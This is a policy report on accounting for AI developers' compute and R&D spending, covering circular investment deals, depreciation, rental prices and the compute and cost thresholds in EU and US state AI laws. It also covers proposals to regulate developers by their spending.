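Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer. The developer signs a five-year, $10 billion contract with a cloud company, which buys $10 billion of chips to fulfil it. This example ignores profit margins and electricity.

| Event | Headline | Cost of the compute used |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker buys shares in the developer | $10 billion | None |
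| Developer signs the cloud contract | $10 billion | $2 billion a year for five years |
| Cloud company buys the chips | $10 billion | None, because the rent covers it |
| Total | $30 billion | $10 billion over five years |

The three announcements add up to $30 billion, but the only resource is $10 billion of chips. An analyst measuring investment would record $10 billion in the first year, and one measuring use would record $2 billion in each of the five years. Recording both would count the chips twice. If the developer used half the capacity to serve customers, the development cost would be $1 billion a year.

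The chip maker's cash returns to it as sales revenue, so it has in effect swapped chips for shares. This is why critics call such deals circular. But the developer still receives the chips and can train models on them, whatever the source of the money.

National accounts carry a similar risk of double counting. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) explains that when OpenAI trains a model on Amazon's cloud, the payment counts as investment in R&D. Amazon's purchase of the servers also counts as investment. Both entries are correct in GDP, which doesn't deduct for machines wearing out, but adding them together overstates the resources used for training.

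### Suppliers that fund their customers

According to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), the largest developers plan data centres costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, more than their profits cover and possibly more than they can raise themselves. Their suppliers have provided some of the money. Hindustan Times gives the sums that Amazon and Google have put into Anthropic, shown here beside Anthropic's minimum commitments to each.

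| Supplier | Invested in Anthropic | Further investment promised, with conditions | Anthropic's cloud commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | About $18 billion | Up to $15 billion | At least $110 billion |
| Google | About $23 billion | $20 billion | At least $121.3 billion |

The amounts in the table add up to about $307 billion. Anthropic's compute expenses for the first nine months of 2026 were about $18.8 billion across all its suppliers, and only part of that was for development.

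These loops are also less complete than the one in the example. Even if Amazon and Google paid everything they have promised and Anthropic spent all of it on their clouds, the money would cover 30% of the Amazon contract and 35% of the Google one. Anthropic has to get the rest from customers, lenders or other investors.

Cape Fear Advisors found a credit facility in Amazon's accounts that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon meets targets for delivering computing capacity. Any credit Anthropic hasn't drawn has not paid for anything, so it should be counted as zero. The total should also exclude the $12.3 billion gain that Amazon recorded in one quarter, mainly because its Anthropic shares had risen in value.

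Funding announcements can also overlap. Anthropic disclosed that its Series H funding round included $15 billion that large cloud companies had previously committed, $5 billion of it from Amazon. A total that includes both those pledges and the whole round counts the $15 billion twice.

In a more complicated deal called Big Sky, a separate company borrowed about $35 billion, bought Google-designed chips and leased them to Anthropic, while Broadcom guaranteed $29 billion of the debt. The loan, the guarantee, the chip sale and the lease all concern the same chips. Cape Fear Advisors traced the deal through the filings of four companies and noticed that Broadcom calls the beneficiary "a customer" in its filing but names Anthropic in its press release. An analyst who didn't match the two documents could list the deal twice.

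Microsoft invested over $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, and close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs in 2025 went to Microsoft. Microsoft also paid OpenAI $303 million that year as a customer. The two 2025 payments bought different things, so the smaller should not be subtracted from the larger. The development account should include the research share of OpenAI's compute bill and exclude Microsoft's investment.

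Nvidia is linked to xAI directly, not through a cloud company. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* reports that Nvidia joined xAI's $20 billion funding round and that xAI's Colossus system ran on 100,000 Nvidia chips. The cost of any chips xAI owns is their depreciation, whether or not Nvidia's investment helped pay for them.

Press estimates of the combined value of such deals exceed $800 billion, and one reaches $1.15 trillion. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) points out that these totals combine signed contracts, announcements and letters of intent. It classes even OpenAI's $300 billion agreement with Oracle as a reported contract with undisclosed terms. Even without double counting, such a total would include a good deal of money that nobody is yet obliged to pay.

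### Depreciation and the life of a chip

The formula treats owned machines differently from the OECD's rules. The OECD records the full price of an asset in the year of purchase and excludes depreciation, which keeps the figures close to traceable payments. National accountants instead estimate the yearly cost of using assets, including the return the money could have earned elsewhere. Either method avoids double counting if an analyst uses it consistently.

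The difference is large when purchases are growing quickly. Suppose a developer buys $10 billion of chips in one year, $20 billion in the next and $40 billion in the third. The OECD's method gives $40 billion for the third year, while spreading each purchase evenly over five years gives $14 billion. The lower figure better measures the compute used that year, and the higher one shows how much the developer is adding for later.

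The result also depends on the earlier guess about how long chips last. Carpinelli and colleagues note that heat can make chips fail sooner, but that companies can also move old chips to less demanding work. An analyst who assumes that one developer's chips last longer than another's could report a difference in spending where none exists.

Interest must also be treated consistently. The OECD excludes interest charges, but Epoch AI's annual cost includes a return on the money tied up. Spreading $26 billion for servers and networking evenly over five years gives depreciation of $5.2 billion a year, while Epoch's factor of 0.24 gives $6.2 billion. An analyst who uses Epoch's factor shouldn't also add interest on the loan used to buy the machines.

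### Discounts, credits and suppliers' margins

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips costs about $4.5 million to install, including its share of the building, and about $0.2 million a year to run. Renting an equivalent rack at cloud companies' published prices costs $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. The table compares those prices with the owner's cost, using Epoch AI's factors, and with the $1.34 to $2 an hour assumed earlier for negotiated contracts.

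| Basis | Cost of the rack per year | Cost per H100-equivalent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's cost | About $1.1 million | About $0.70 |
| Negotiated contract | $2.1–3.2 million | $1.34–2.00 |
| Published price | $6.6–10.1 million | $4.10–6.30 |

The same compute could therefore be counted as $1.1 million or $10.1 million. The gap between owning and renting is smaller for older chips. An earlier version of Epoch AI's cost model, based on H100 servers, gave $10.8 million per megawatt per year, or about $1.80 per chip-hour.

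The OECD's rule is to record what the purchaser paid, which for a developer that rents hardware includes the hardware owner's profit. This is the right rule for measuring a developer's budget. To compare OpenAI's physical resources with Google's, an analyst could value both companies' hardware at what it would cost an owner, but would need to label the result as an estimate. Even an owner's cost includes Nvidia's profit on the chips.

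Cloud credits are easy to overvalue because their published price can exceed what the developer would otherwise have paid. Suppose a cloud company gives a developer credits for compute with a published price of $10 million, but the developer would have paid $4 million for that compute under an ordinary contract, so the support is worth $4 million. If the cloud company gave the credits in exchange for shares, they are an investment made in computing time, but the account should still record the $4 million of compute when the developer uses it.

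Whether to add subsidies depends on how the other terms were priced. The OECD's purchase price is the price after any subsidy, so an account built from a developer's actual bills has to add the subsidy back to show all the resources used. An account built from chip counts and ordinary market prices already includes the subsidized amount. In the earlier example of a city paying 40% of a 100-million-yuan compute bill, the first method adds 40 million yuan of support to the developer's 60 million, while the second starts with the full 100 million and adds nothing.

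### Exchange rates and local prices

Converting a Chinese budget into dollars at the market exchange rate understates what the budget buys locally. ChinaTalk estimates that building a 400-megawatt data centre costs about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in the United States. With the hardware bill of nearly $4.2 billion given earlier, the Chinese centre costs about $6.6 billion at the exchange rate.

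Repricing the building at American costs raises the total to $8.2 billion. Applying the same adjustment to the hardware would raise it to $11 billion, which is wrong because cheap construction labour doesn't make chips cheaper. Only goods and services with local prices, such as buildings and salaries, should be adjusted. The adjusted total also doesn't show how much computing the Chinese hardware can do, which has to be measured in FLOP or H100-equivalents.

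### The development share of a mixed fleet

When an asset has several uses, the OECD recommends dividing its cost in proportion to use, measured, for example, by staff numbers, time or floor space. Chip-hours are the natural measure for a data centre, but developers don't publish them.

To estimate how many of Google's chips go to AI development, we need Google DeepMind's share of the chips and the fraction of that share it uses for development. Epoch AI puts DeepMind's share of Google's running chips at 32% to 67%. Nobody has published how DeepMind divides its chips between development and serving customers, so the 40% to 60% used here for development is an assumption. Multiplying the two low figures gives 13% of Google's chips, and multiplying the two high figures gives 40%. Out of 3.42 million H100-equivalents, that is about 440,000 to 1.4 million. Better data on how DeepMind uses its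 chips would narrow this range far more than a more exact count of Google's chips.

### Combining ranges

Adding all the low estimates and then all the high ones usually gives too wide a range, because independent errors partly cancel out. Epoch AI's medians for the five large American developers at the end of 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. The lower ends of its 90% intervals add up to 4.3 million, and the upper ends to 8.8 million. If the five errors were independent, the combined 90% interval would be roughly 5.2 million to 7.5 million.

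The errors aren't fully independent, since a mistake about installation delays would push the DeepMind and Meta estimates in the same direction. The right interval is therefore between the narrow and the wide one. A simulation can account for this shared error by drawing one installation delay in each run and applying it to every developer whose estimate depends on it.

The same approach gives a rough value for development compute. The calculation below uses the narrower capacity range, negotiated rental prices and an assumed development share.

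| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity, H100-equivalents | 5.2 million | 6.1 million | 7.5 million |
| Price per hour | $1.34 | $1.67 | $2.00 |
| Development share | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Development compute per year | $24 billion | $45 billion | $79 billion |

These are annual rates based on the chips available at the end of 2025. Spending during 2025 was lower because the fleets were still growing. The table prices Google's own chips as if DeepMind rented them, and leaves out staff and data. The three inputs are unlikely to all be at their low ends or all at their high ends, so the lowest and highest results are closer to limits than to a 90% interval.

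### Checking money against power

A dollar estimate should roughly match the machines that the money could have bought or rented. OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts during 2025. It averaged about 1.25 gigawatts if it grew by the same amount each month, or 1.13 if it grew by the same percentage.

That capacity would have cost an owner between $9.6 billion and $13.5 billion for the year, based on annual costs per megawatt of $8.5 million for GB200 servers and $10.8 million for H100 servers in Epoch AI's two models. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing, 21% to 70% more than an owner would have paid.

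The provider's profit could explain that gap, as could storage and other services on the same bill. The check would have raised questions if OpenAI had paid $5 billion or $40 billion, but it can't confirm the figure to within a few billion dollars.

Electricity alone is a poor check on spending. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, average use of 71% of capacity and 14% extra for cooling and losses. On these assumptions, a one-gigawatt centre would spend about $590 million a year on electricity, only 7% of the centre's total annual cost. Replacing old chips with new ones could also greatly change its computing power without changing the electricity bill.

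### What a mismatch would prove

If a developer seems to have far more chips than its reported spending could rent, someone else may be paying for hidden capacity. The developer may also own old machines that it has finished depreciating, receive credits, or have an unusually cheap contract. Or the analyst may have based the chip estimate on the whole facility's power, mistaking it for the power of the computing equipment alone.

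If reported spending is too high for the known chips, it may include a deposit on future capacity or an expensive short-term contract. The same gap can appear in chip makers' accounts because, as Epoch AI notes, chip makers may record a sale before the cloud company receives the machines. The missing chips may also be at an unmapped site. The sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute, so failing to find a chip there is very weak evidence that anyone has hidden it.

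Agreement between the spending estimate and the power estimate doesn't rule out hidden spending. If a developer kept a data centre out of both its accounts and its published power figures, the two estimates would agree and both would be too low. The check works only if the sources are independent, for example when the spending figure comes from an audited bill and the power figure from a utility's records.

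Hidden capacity could also fit within the error ranges. The top of Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI is about 440,000 H100-equivalents above the median. Renting that many would cost $5.2 billion to $7.7 billion a year at the negotiated prices above. At 25% utilisation, they could perform about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP in three months, 86 times the 10^25 FLOP run used as an example earlier. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has a hidden programme of this size, but these estimates are too imprecise to reveal one.

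A mismatch is therefore a reason to ask for contracts, meter readings and chip inventories. It becomes strong evidence of undisclosed resources only if it exceeds the combined error ranges and those records don't explain it.

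## Accounting rules behind legal thresholds for cost and compute

Several laws now place extra duties on developers of the most capable AI models. To decide which developers are covered, lawmakers need a test that a company can apply to itself and a court can check. They have tried using the compute that went into a model, the cost of that compute, and the developer's revenue. The first two depend heavily on accounting rules, because a developer can reach very different totals for the same model by counting different parts of the work.

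### The current tests

The EU's AI Act applies a compute threshold to each model, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider must estimate the total compute before the main training run starts, and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the threshold.

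The guidelines also set a compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP for classifying a model as general-purpose, and the model must be able to generate language, or images or video from text. An earlier draft proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure after deciding that some small models in its sample, which academic and non-profit groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

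California, New York and Illinois combine a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents, and large ones must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and summaries of their risk assessments.

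| Law | Compute per model | Cost per model | Company revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | No test | No test |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | No test | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10^26 operations | No test | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | No test | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
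| New York RAISE Act, original text | 10^26 operations | $100 million | No test |

The New York thresholds come from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois thresholds come from an engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that the enacted Illinois definitions are materially identical to those of the other two states.

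New York is the only one of these jurisdictions to have enacted a cost test. California's legislature passed a bill with a similar test in 2024, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. The first version of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered a model only if it met both the compute test and a $100 million cost test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it lacked specificity, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Amendments she signed in March 2026 replaced the spending test for large developers with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains, and also removed the cost test for models.

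The abandoned test priced the final training run at average published American cloud prices, whatever the developer had paid. A company using its own chips would therefore have got the same figure as one renting them, which would have removed the gap between owners and tenants described in earlier sections. But the test would have excluded few models. At 25% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP takes about 112 million H100-hours, which would cost about $460 million at $4.10 an hour, the low end of the published prices given earlier.

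### Deciding which work to count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), by Casper, Bailey and Schreier of MIT, Stanford and the Future of Life Institute, proposes seven principles for writing legal tests based on cost and compute. The principles are meant to produce rules that developers can follow, that are hard to game, and that give developers no reason to cut safety work. The paper's definition of cost covers technical work such as preparing data, training and testing but excludes salaries and hardware purchases, so it is narrower than the development cost calculated in the previous section.

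Casper and colleagues' first principle is to count all the technical cost and compute that go into developing the final system. The main loophole this closes is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. The new model can be cheap to train because someone has already paid for the teacher. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the compute used for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek partly distilled to make V3. They accept that some cases will stay unclear, such as basic research that a developer later uses in a model.

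The Commission's final guidelines don't go nearly as far. Casper and colleagues welcomed an earlier draft because it counted teacher models, but the final version excludes the compute used to train them. It also excludes failed experiments and exploratory research, on the grounds that these improve a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". It does count private synthetic data, including data the developer discards. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100.

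The annex to the European Commission's guidelines expressly excludes the teacher's training from a distilled model's compute, even where the teacher and student are the same model. But the legal commentary *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says that a distilled version carries the compute of the original. The guidelines give this reading some support, because they treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model. A distilled version might therefore inherit the original's legal status but not its FLOP count.

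The second principle is to exclude open resources that a developer gets for free. Their production is often poorly documented, and anyone can use them, so tracing their cost would take a lot of work and reveal little about a particular developer. But this exclusion creates a loophole. A developer could spend 8 × 10^25 FLOP on a base model, publish it, start training it further two months later with another 5 × 10^25, and claim that only the second amount counts. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators count anything the developer itself released shortly before the new project, for example within six months. The total would then be 1.3 × 10^26, above the states' threshold.

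Safety work needs an exemption for a different reason. If every operation counted, a developer just below a threshold could stay there by doing less testing. The third principle therefore exempts work that only reduces risks to society, such as removing child sexual abuse material from training data, teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, or testing it for national security risks. Because developers could be tempted to relabel ordinary improvements as safety work, they would have to justify each exemption to an auditor. The Commission's exemption is narrower and covers tests but not training that changes the model, so refusal training appears to count toward the threshold.

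### Estimates, reports and thresholds

A developer that pays to query a rival's closed model can't know how much compute each answer took. If the law required an exact figure, the developer could not comply and might leave the queries out. The fourth principle allows reasonable estimates. For example, if the developer paid $2 million and assumes that half covered compute at $2 per chip-hour, it can estimate 500,000 chip-hours, or about 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP at 25% utilisation. The Commission also accepts estimates, provided the developer believes they are accurate to within 30% and documents its assumptions.

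Developers can also use estimates and exemptions to hide compute, so the fifth principle requires an itemised report. For each activity, the developer would describe the work, show its calculation, and explain any estimate or exemption. The Commission asks only for a total to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and a description of how the provider estimated it. A regulator can't easily tell from these whether the provider left out, for example, the compute used to generate a large batch of synthetic data.

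The sixth principle of Casper and colleagues is to set separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which is enough to trigger the law. A developer could avoid a compute threshold by paying people to write data, which is expensive but needs no compute, or avoid a cost threshold by generating data with a model, which is cheap but needs a lot of compute. The original RAISE Act instead required a model to exceed both thresholds, so a developer could avoid the law by staying below just one.

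The seventh principle is to update thresholds regularly, because even good ones go out of date. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26 FLOP, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. By then, a law aimed at the frontier would cover many models well behind it. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the training compute of frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, training compute grows tenfold, the difference between the EU's threshold and the states', in only about 20 months.

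Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing the rules every three to six months. California's technology department must do so every year, starting by January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold itself through a delegated act.

### One model, two totals

Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 12 trillion tokens (pieces of text), starting from weights it had already trained on 3 trillion tokens. The developer also trained a teacher model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and used it to generate 2 trillion tokens of private data, most of which the developer discarded. These figures are invented.

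For ordinary large language models, the Commission's guidelines give an approximation:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

Generating text takes about a third as much compute per token as training, so the factor for synthetic data is 2.

| Work | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 6 × 100 billion × 12 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 |
| Earlier training of the same weights | 6 × 100 billion × 3 trillion | 1.8 × 10^24 |
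| Synthetic data, including discards | 2 × 400 billion × 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10^24 |
| Training the teacher | 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion | 36 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 46.6 × 10^24 |

A rule that counts only the final training run gives 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A rule that counts everything in the table gives 4.66 × 10^25, more than four times the threshold. At the earlier rate of about $22 million per 10^25 FLOP, the developer could truthfully report a cost of $16 million under the first rule or just over $100 million under the second.

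The Commission's rule leaves out the teacher's training but includes the other three rows, for a total of 1.06 × 10^25. That is just over the threshold, but the permitted error is 30%, so an honest estimate of 8.2 × 10^24 would be acceptable and would keep the model below the threshold. Casper and colleagues' principles would also give 1.06 × 10^25 if an unrelated company had trained the teacher and released it openly.

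The state laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Their definitions don't mention synthetic data or teacher models, so a developer could read them as covering only the first two rows of the table. If every amount in the table were ten times larger, those two rows would total 9 × 10^25 operations, just short of the 10^26 threshold, although the whole project would have used 4.66 × 10^26.

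### The case for a shared standard

Developers and regulators already have several incompatible rules to choose from. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has published guidelines that count end-to-end training but not the training of a teacher model. The Commission also counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations but didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted, as *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out.

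Financial accounting deals with a similar problem. Companies could record the same sale in many ways, so accounting standards specify when to record it and at what value. Investors can then compare companies, and auditors can check the figures against a rule. Casper and colleagues borrow two practices from this system. Their itemised reports resemble companies' SEC filings, and their estimates resemble "fair value", which accountants use for assets whose worth must be estimated.

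A compute standard could settle basic questions such as how to measure utilisation. In one of its examples, the Commission estimates that a model trained for 370,000 hours on H100 chips used 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation. With the 25% used elsewhere in this report, the estimate would be half as large, a much bigger difference than the permitted 30%. Developers can measure their own utilisation, and a standard could require them to report it along with their chip-hours, which an auditor could compare with cloud bills.

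Casper and colleagues acknowledge that detailed accounts take time to prepare and contain sensitive information. An itemised report would show roughly how much synthetic data a developer used and which models it learned from, which a rival or a foreign intelligence service would value. Regulators would have to protect the reports well or accept less detail. With a detailed standard, developers would also know exactly where the boundaries are, so some will design their projects around them.

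A standard also cannot by itself show that the reported numbers are true. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* observes that neither the AI Act nor Executive Order 14110 set up an independent technical way to check reported compute or find undisclosed training runs.

Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, which start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But under the engrossed bill, auditors check compliance with the section on safety plans and transparency reports, and the compute threshold is in a separate section of definitions. A company that wrongly counts 9 × 10^25 operations, below the threshold, would conclude that the law doesn't apply to it and wouldn't hire an auditor.

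### Four hard cases

A revenue test would miss a state laboratory that has no revenue. A compute test would measure the laboratory correctly, but the law must also apply to governments. New York and Illinois limit the "person" who can be a developer to nongovernmental ones, so a government laboratory seems to fall outside both laws however much compute it uses. New York also exempts academic research at its universities and Empire AI, a research consortium. Under the AI Act, public authorities can be providers, but generally only if they supply a model in the EU as part of a commercial activity. A laboratory that kept its model for its own government's use could therefore stay outside the Act. A cost test like the one in the original RAISE Act could at least put a price on compute that the laboratory got for free.

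The revenue test works well for a developer inside a conglomerate, because the states add the revenue of any company that controls the developer. Alphabet's revenue therefore counts toward Google DeepMind's total, even if DeepMind reports little income of its own. The test is weaker for independent companies with rich investors, because an investor that doesn't control the developer is not an affiliate and its revenue doesn't count. The test also takes effect late. A start-up that raised $5 billion and trained a model with 10^26 operations before selling anything would have only the lighter duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. Measuring compute per model avoids both problems.

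The counting rule matters most when a cheap model is built on an expensive one. The original RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distilled model's own final run cost more than $5 million, which at $4.10 per chip-hour buys only about 10^24 FLOP. That clause would have covered the tenfold version of the example above, provided the student roughly matched its teacher's abilities. The amended law dropped the clause. A company that trained both models would still be a frontier developer because of the teacher, but a company that trained only the student, using outputs bought from the teacher's developer, could fall outside the law altogether.

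Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model, for example by fine-tuning it, becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's *General FAQ* presents this high threshold as a way to spare most developers from the rules. But Casper and colleagues warn that a modest amount of extra training can substantially change what a highly capable model can do, so the one-third rule could miss important changes.

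If four companies in a consortium each contribute 4 × 10^25 operations to one model, none reaches the 10^26 threshold alone, but together they use 1.6 × 10^26. New York and Illinois deal with this by treating joint ventures and groups "acting in concert" as a single person. Casper and colleagues likewise define a developer to include several legal entities in a formal partnership. The Commission usually holds the consortium's coordinator responsible.

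Revenue is harder to assign in such a case. A new company with no sales and four equal owners may have no controlling owner, and therefore no affiliates whose revenue would count. To count the owners' revenue, a regulator would have to argue that they are acting together as the developer. If a cost test covers only the final training run, the partners could also lower the counted cost by dividing the work into stages and calling only the last one final. None of these rules clearly covers companies that build on one another's public releases without an agreement.

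### Simple thresholds as a first filter

Few defenders of compute thresholds think that compute measures danger. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy for what a model can do, but argues that it is the most suitable one for now. Compute combines model size and the amount of training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily, even before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. California's law sets similar goals for its yearly reviews, favouring definitions that are simple, that developers can apply early, and that outsiders can verify.

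The first test needs less accuracy if its result can be revised later. Under the AI Act, a provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, although its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, so it could still designate the example model even if the developer estimated its training compute at 8.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Mistakes in counting matter more under the states' definition of a frontier model, which sets a hard limit. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside that definition however capable it is.

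A narrow count with a lower threshold could also achieve much of what a full count does. In the example, the final run was about 15% of the total. If that proportion were the same for every model, a threshold of 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP for the final run would cover the same models as one of 10^25 FLOP for the whole project, with much less paperwork.

The final run's share of R&D compute spending isn't fixed, though. It ranged from about 10% to 23% at the three developers that Denain and Wu studied, and those companies had no legal reason to shrink their final runs. Distillation would let a developer make the final run much smaller. Simple counting is therefore good enough for ordinary models far above or below a threshold, but distilled models and borderline cases need the itemised accounts.

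## Using spending figures to oversee or limit developers

Most of the laws in the previous section focus on individual models. A government could instead consider a developer's total research spending across all its models. It could use that total to decide which companies a law covers, or require developers to report it in confidence. It could also require a minimum share of spending to go to safety work, or cap the total. No country does all of this, and most proposals leave part of the arrangement unspecified. The table shows what each use would need.

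| Use of the figure | Who reports | Who checks | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for regulation | Any developer near the threshold | A regulator, starting from audited accounts | Duties such as disclosure or outside testing |
| Confidential report | Every developer the law covers | The agency or supervised body that receives it | Questions and inspections, but no automatic limit |
| Minimum safety share | The developer, project by project | An auditor with a fixed definition of safety work | A public finding or a penalty for falling short |
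| Limit on spending or compute | The developer and its suppliers | A regulator or the other parties to an agreement | The developer stops the excess work |

The uses lower in the table need a more exact figure. A trigger only has to separate companies that spend billions from those that spend millions, while a limit has to work even when developers try to move costs outside it.

### Regulation triggered by research spending

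Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large AI developers as companies, not particular models. Their sample clause applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer this amount as an illustration and say a legislature could choose another, or count only compute.

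They argue against model thresholds because developers now improve models in ways that training compute doesn't measure. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations to train. Models of this kind also do better with more computing time to answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. Companies and their budgets change more slowly than models do, and legislators can follow a budget more easily than a training method. A law written around models would also not cover risks that come from the developer itself, such as failing to guard a powerful algorithm or hiring someone who sabotages its safety systems.

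CSET, the Georgetown centre behind one of the 2018 estimates of Chinese spending, considers compute relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply with a list of awkward cases, such as a training run that fails halfway and restarts, or a model that keeps learning after release. These are real problems, but spending is also hard to measure. The sample clause doesn't specify whether a developer should count chips when it buys them or as they wear out. Suppose a company buys $3 billion of chips that will last five years and uses half of them for frontier research. Its spending in the first year is $1.5 billion if it counts the chips at purchase and $300 million if it counts them as they wear out, so the choice of method decides whether the law applies.

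That ambiguity hardly matters for the largest developers, because no plausible accounting choice would bring Anthropic's research spending below $1 billion a year. MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than $250 million on R&D compute in about a year. The trigger works well because this gap is so wide, and it would work less well for a developer whose spending fell in between.

It would also exempt MiniMax and Z.ai even if their models became dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this. They think that if dangerous capabilities spread to models well behind the frontier, regulating the leading developers will still be necessary but may not be adequate, and they admit they don't have a very good answer for the rest.

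Ball and Ramakrishnan are less worried about evasion. A developer that spends $2.4 billion could set up three companies that spend $800 million each, but American law already has ways to treat related companies as one, including common-control tests in banking and "veil piercing", in which a court looks past a company to its owners. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect bad-faith splitting to be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier. That seems right for subsidiaries, but a bigger loophole may be the clause's definition of covered research, which depends on the "express or foreseeable aim" of building models with broad, human-like reasoning. A conglomerate could describe some of the same work as research for its search engine.

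The paper is about what should trigger regulation, so it leaves open what regulated developers would have to do. Their duties could be as light as regular disclosure or as heavy as the licensing and constant inspection that nuclear plants face. In between, a developer might have to appoint a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or hire independent safety auditors for risky decisions. Regular disclosure would at least avoid arguments about what counts as a new model, because the company would report every few months on everything it was training or running.

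Anthropic has since proposed a trigger that uses the same sum. According to The Decoder, its June 2026 framework would cover developers that use more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn $500 million from AI or spend $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a well-funded start-up with no sales, which the revenue tests in state law would cover only once its revenue had grown enough. Qualified third parties would test the developer's models for four kinds of risk, and a government agency could block a model that failed. The framework uses spending to help decide which developers it covers but does not limit how much they spend.

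### Confidential reports to a regulator

The United States came close to requiring confidential reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers planning training runs above 10^26 operations and from owners of very large computing clusters. The proposal followed from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the rule was final. The reports would have covered training plans, security and test results, but not budgets.

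A developer's spending report to a regulator could be short, covering its compute bill from each supplier, the chip-hours used for research and for customers, research staff costs, and the names of any separate companies that own the hardware. Anthropic's prospectus already discloses its total compute bill, so the split between research and customer use would be far more useful to a regulator than a more precise total.

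A government agency could check the reports itself, or supervise an industry body that does. Lawfare describes the second option, a self-regulatory organisation like those for American securities firms. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, and it would enforce them directly. A developer could appeal to the supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect the industry to capture such a body, and Lawfare proposes to address this by carefully designing its governance and the agency's powers over it. Because the body's members are competitors, its staff would also have to keep each company's spending figures from the others.

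Developers have good reason to object to disclosing a quarterly spending breakdown. It could show a rival that a company had moved a third of its research compute into reinforcement learning, months before any model came out. The first attempts at close outside supervision suggest that a promise of confidentiality doesn't fully resolve this concern. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in 2026 to give embedded evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the evaluators haven't received all of that access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect.

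However, a spending report requires much less information than an evaluator needs. It can leave out code, algorithms and project names, and give shares rounded to the nearest five per cent. The detailed records could stay at the company, where an inspector could read them without taking copies. This wouldn't hide everything from the inspector, but it would make a leak much less useful.

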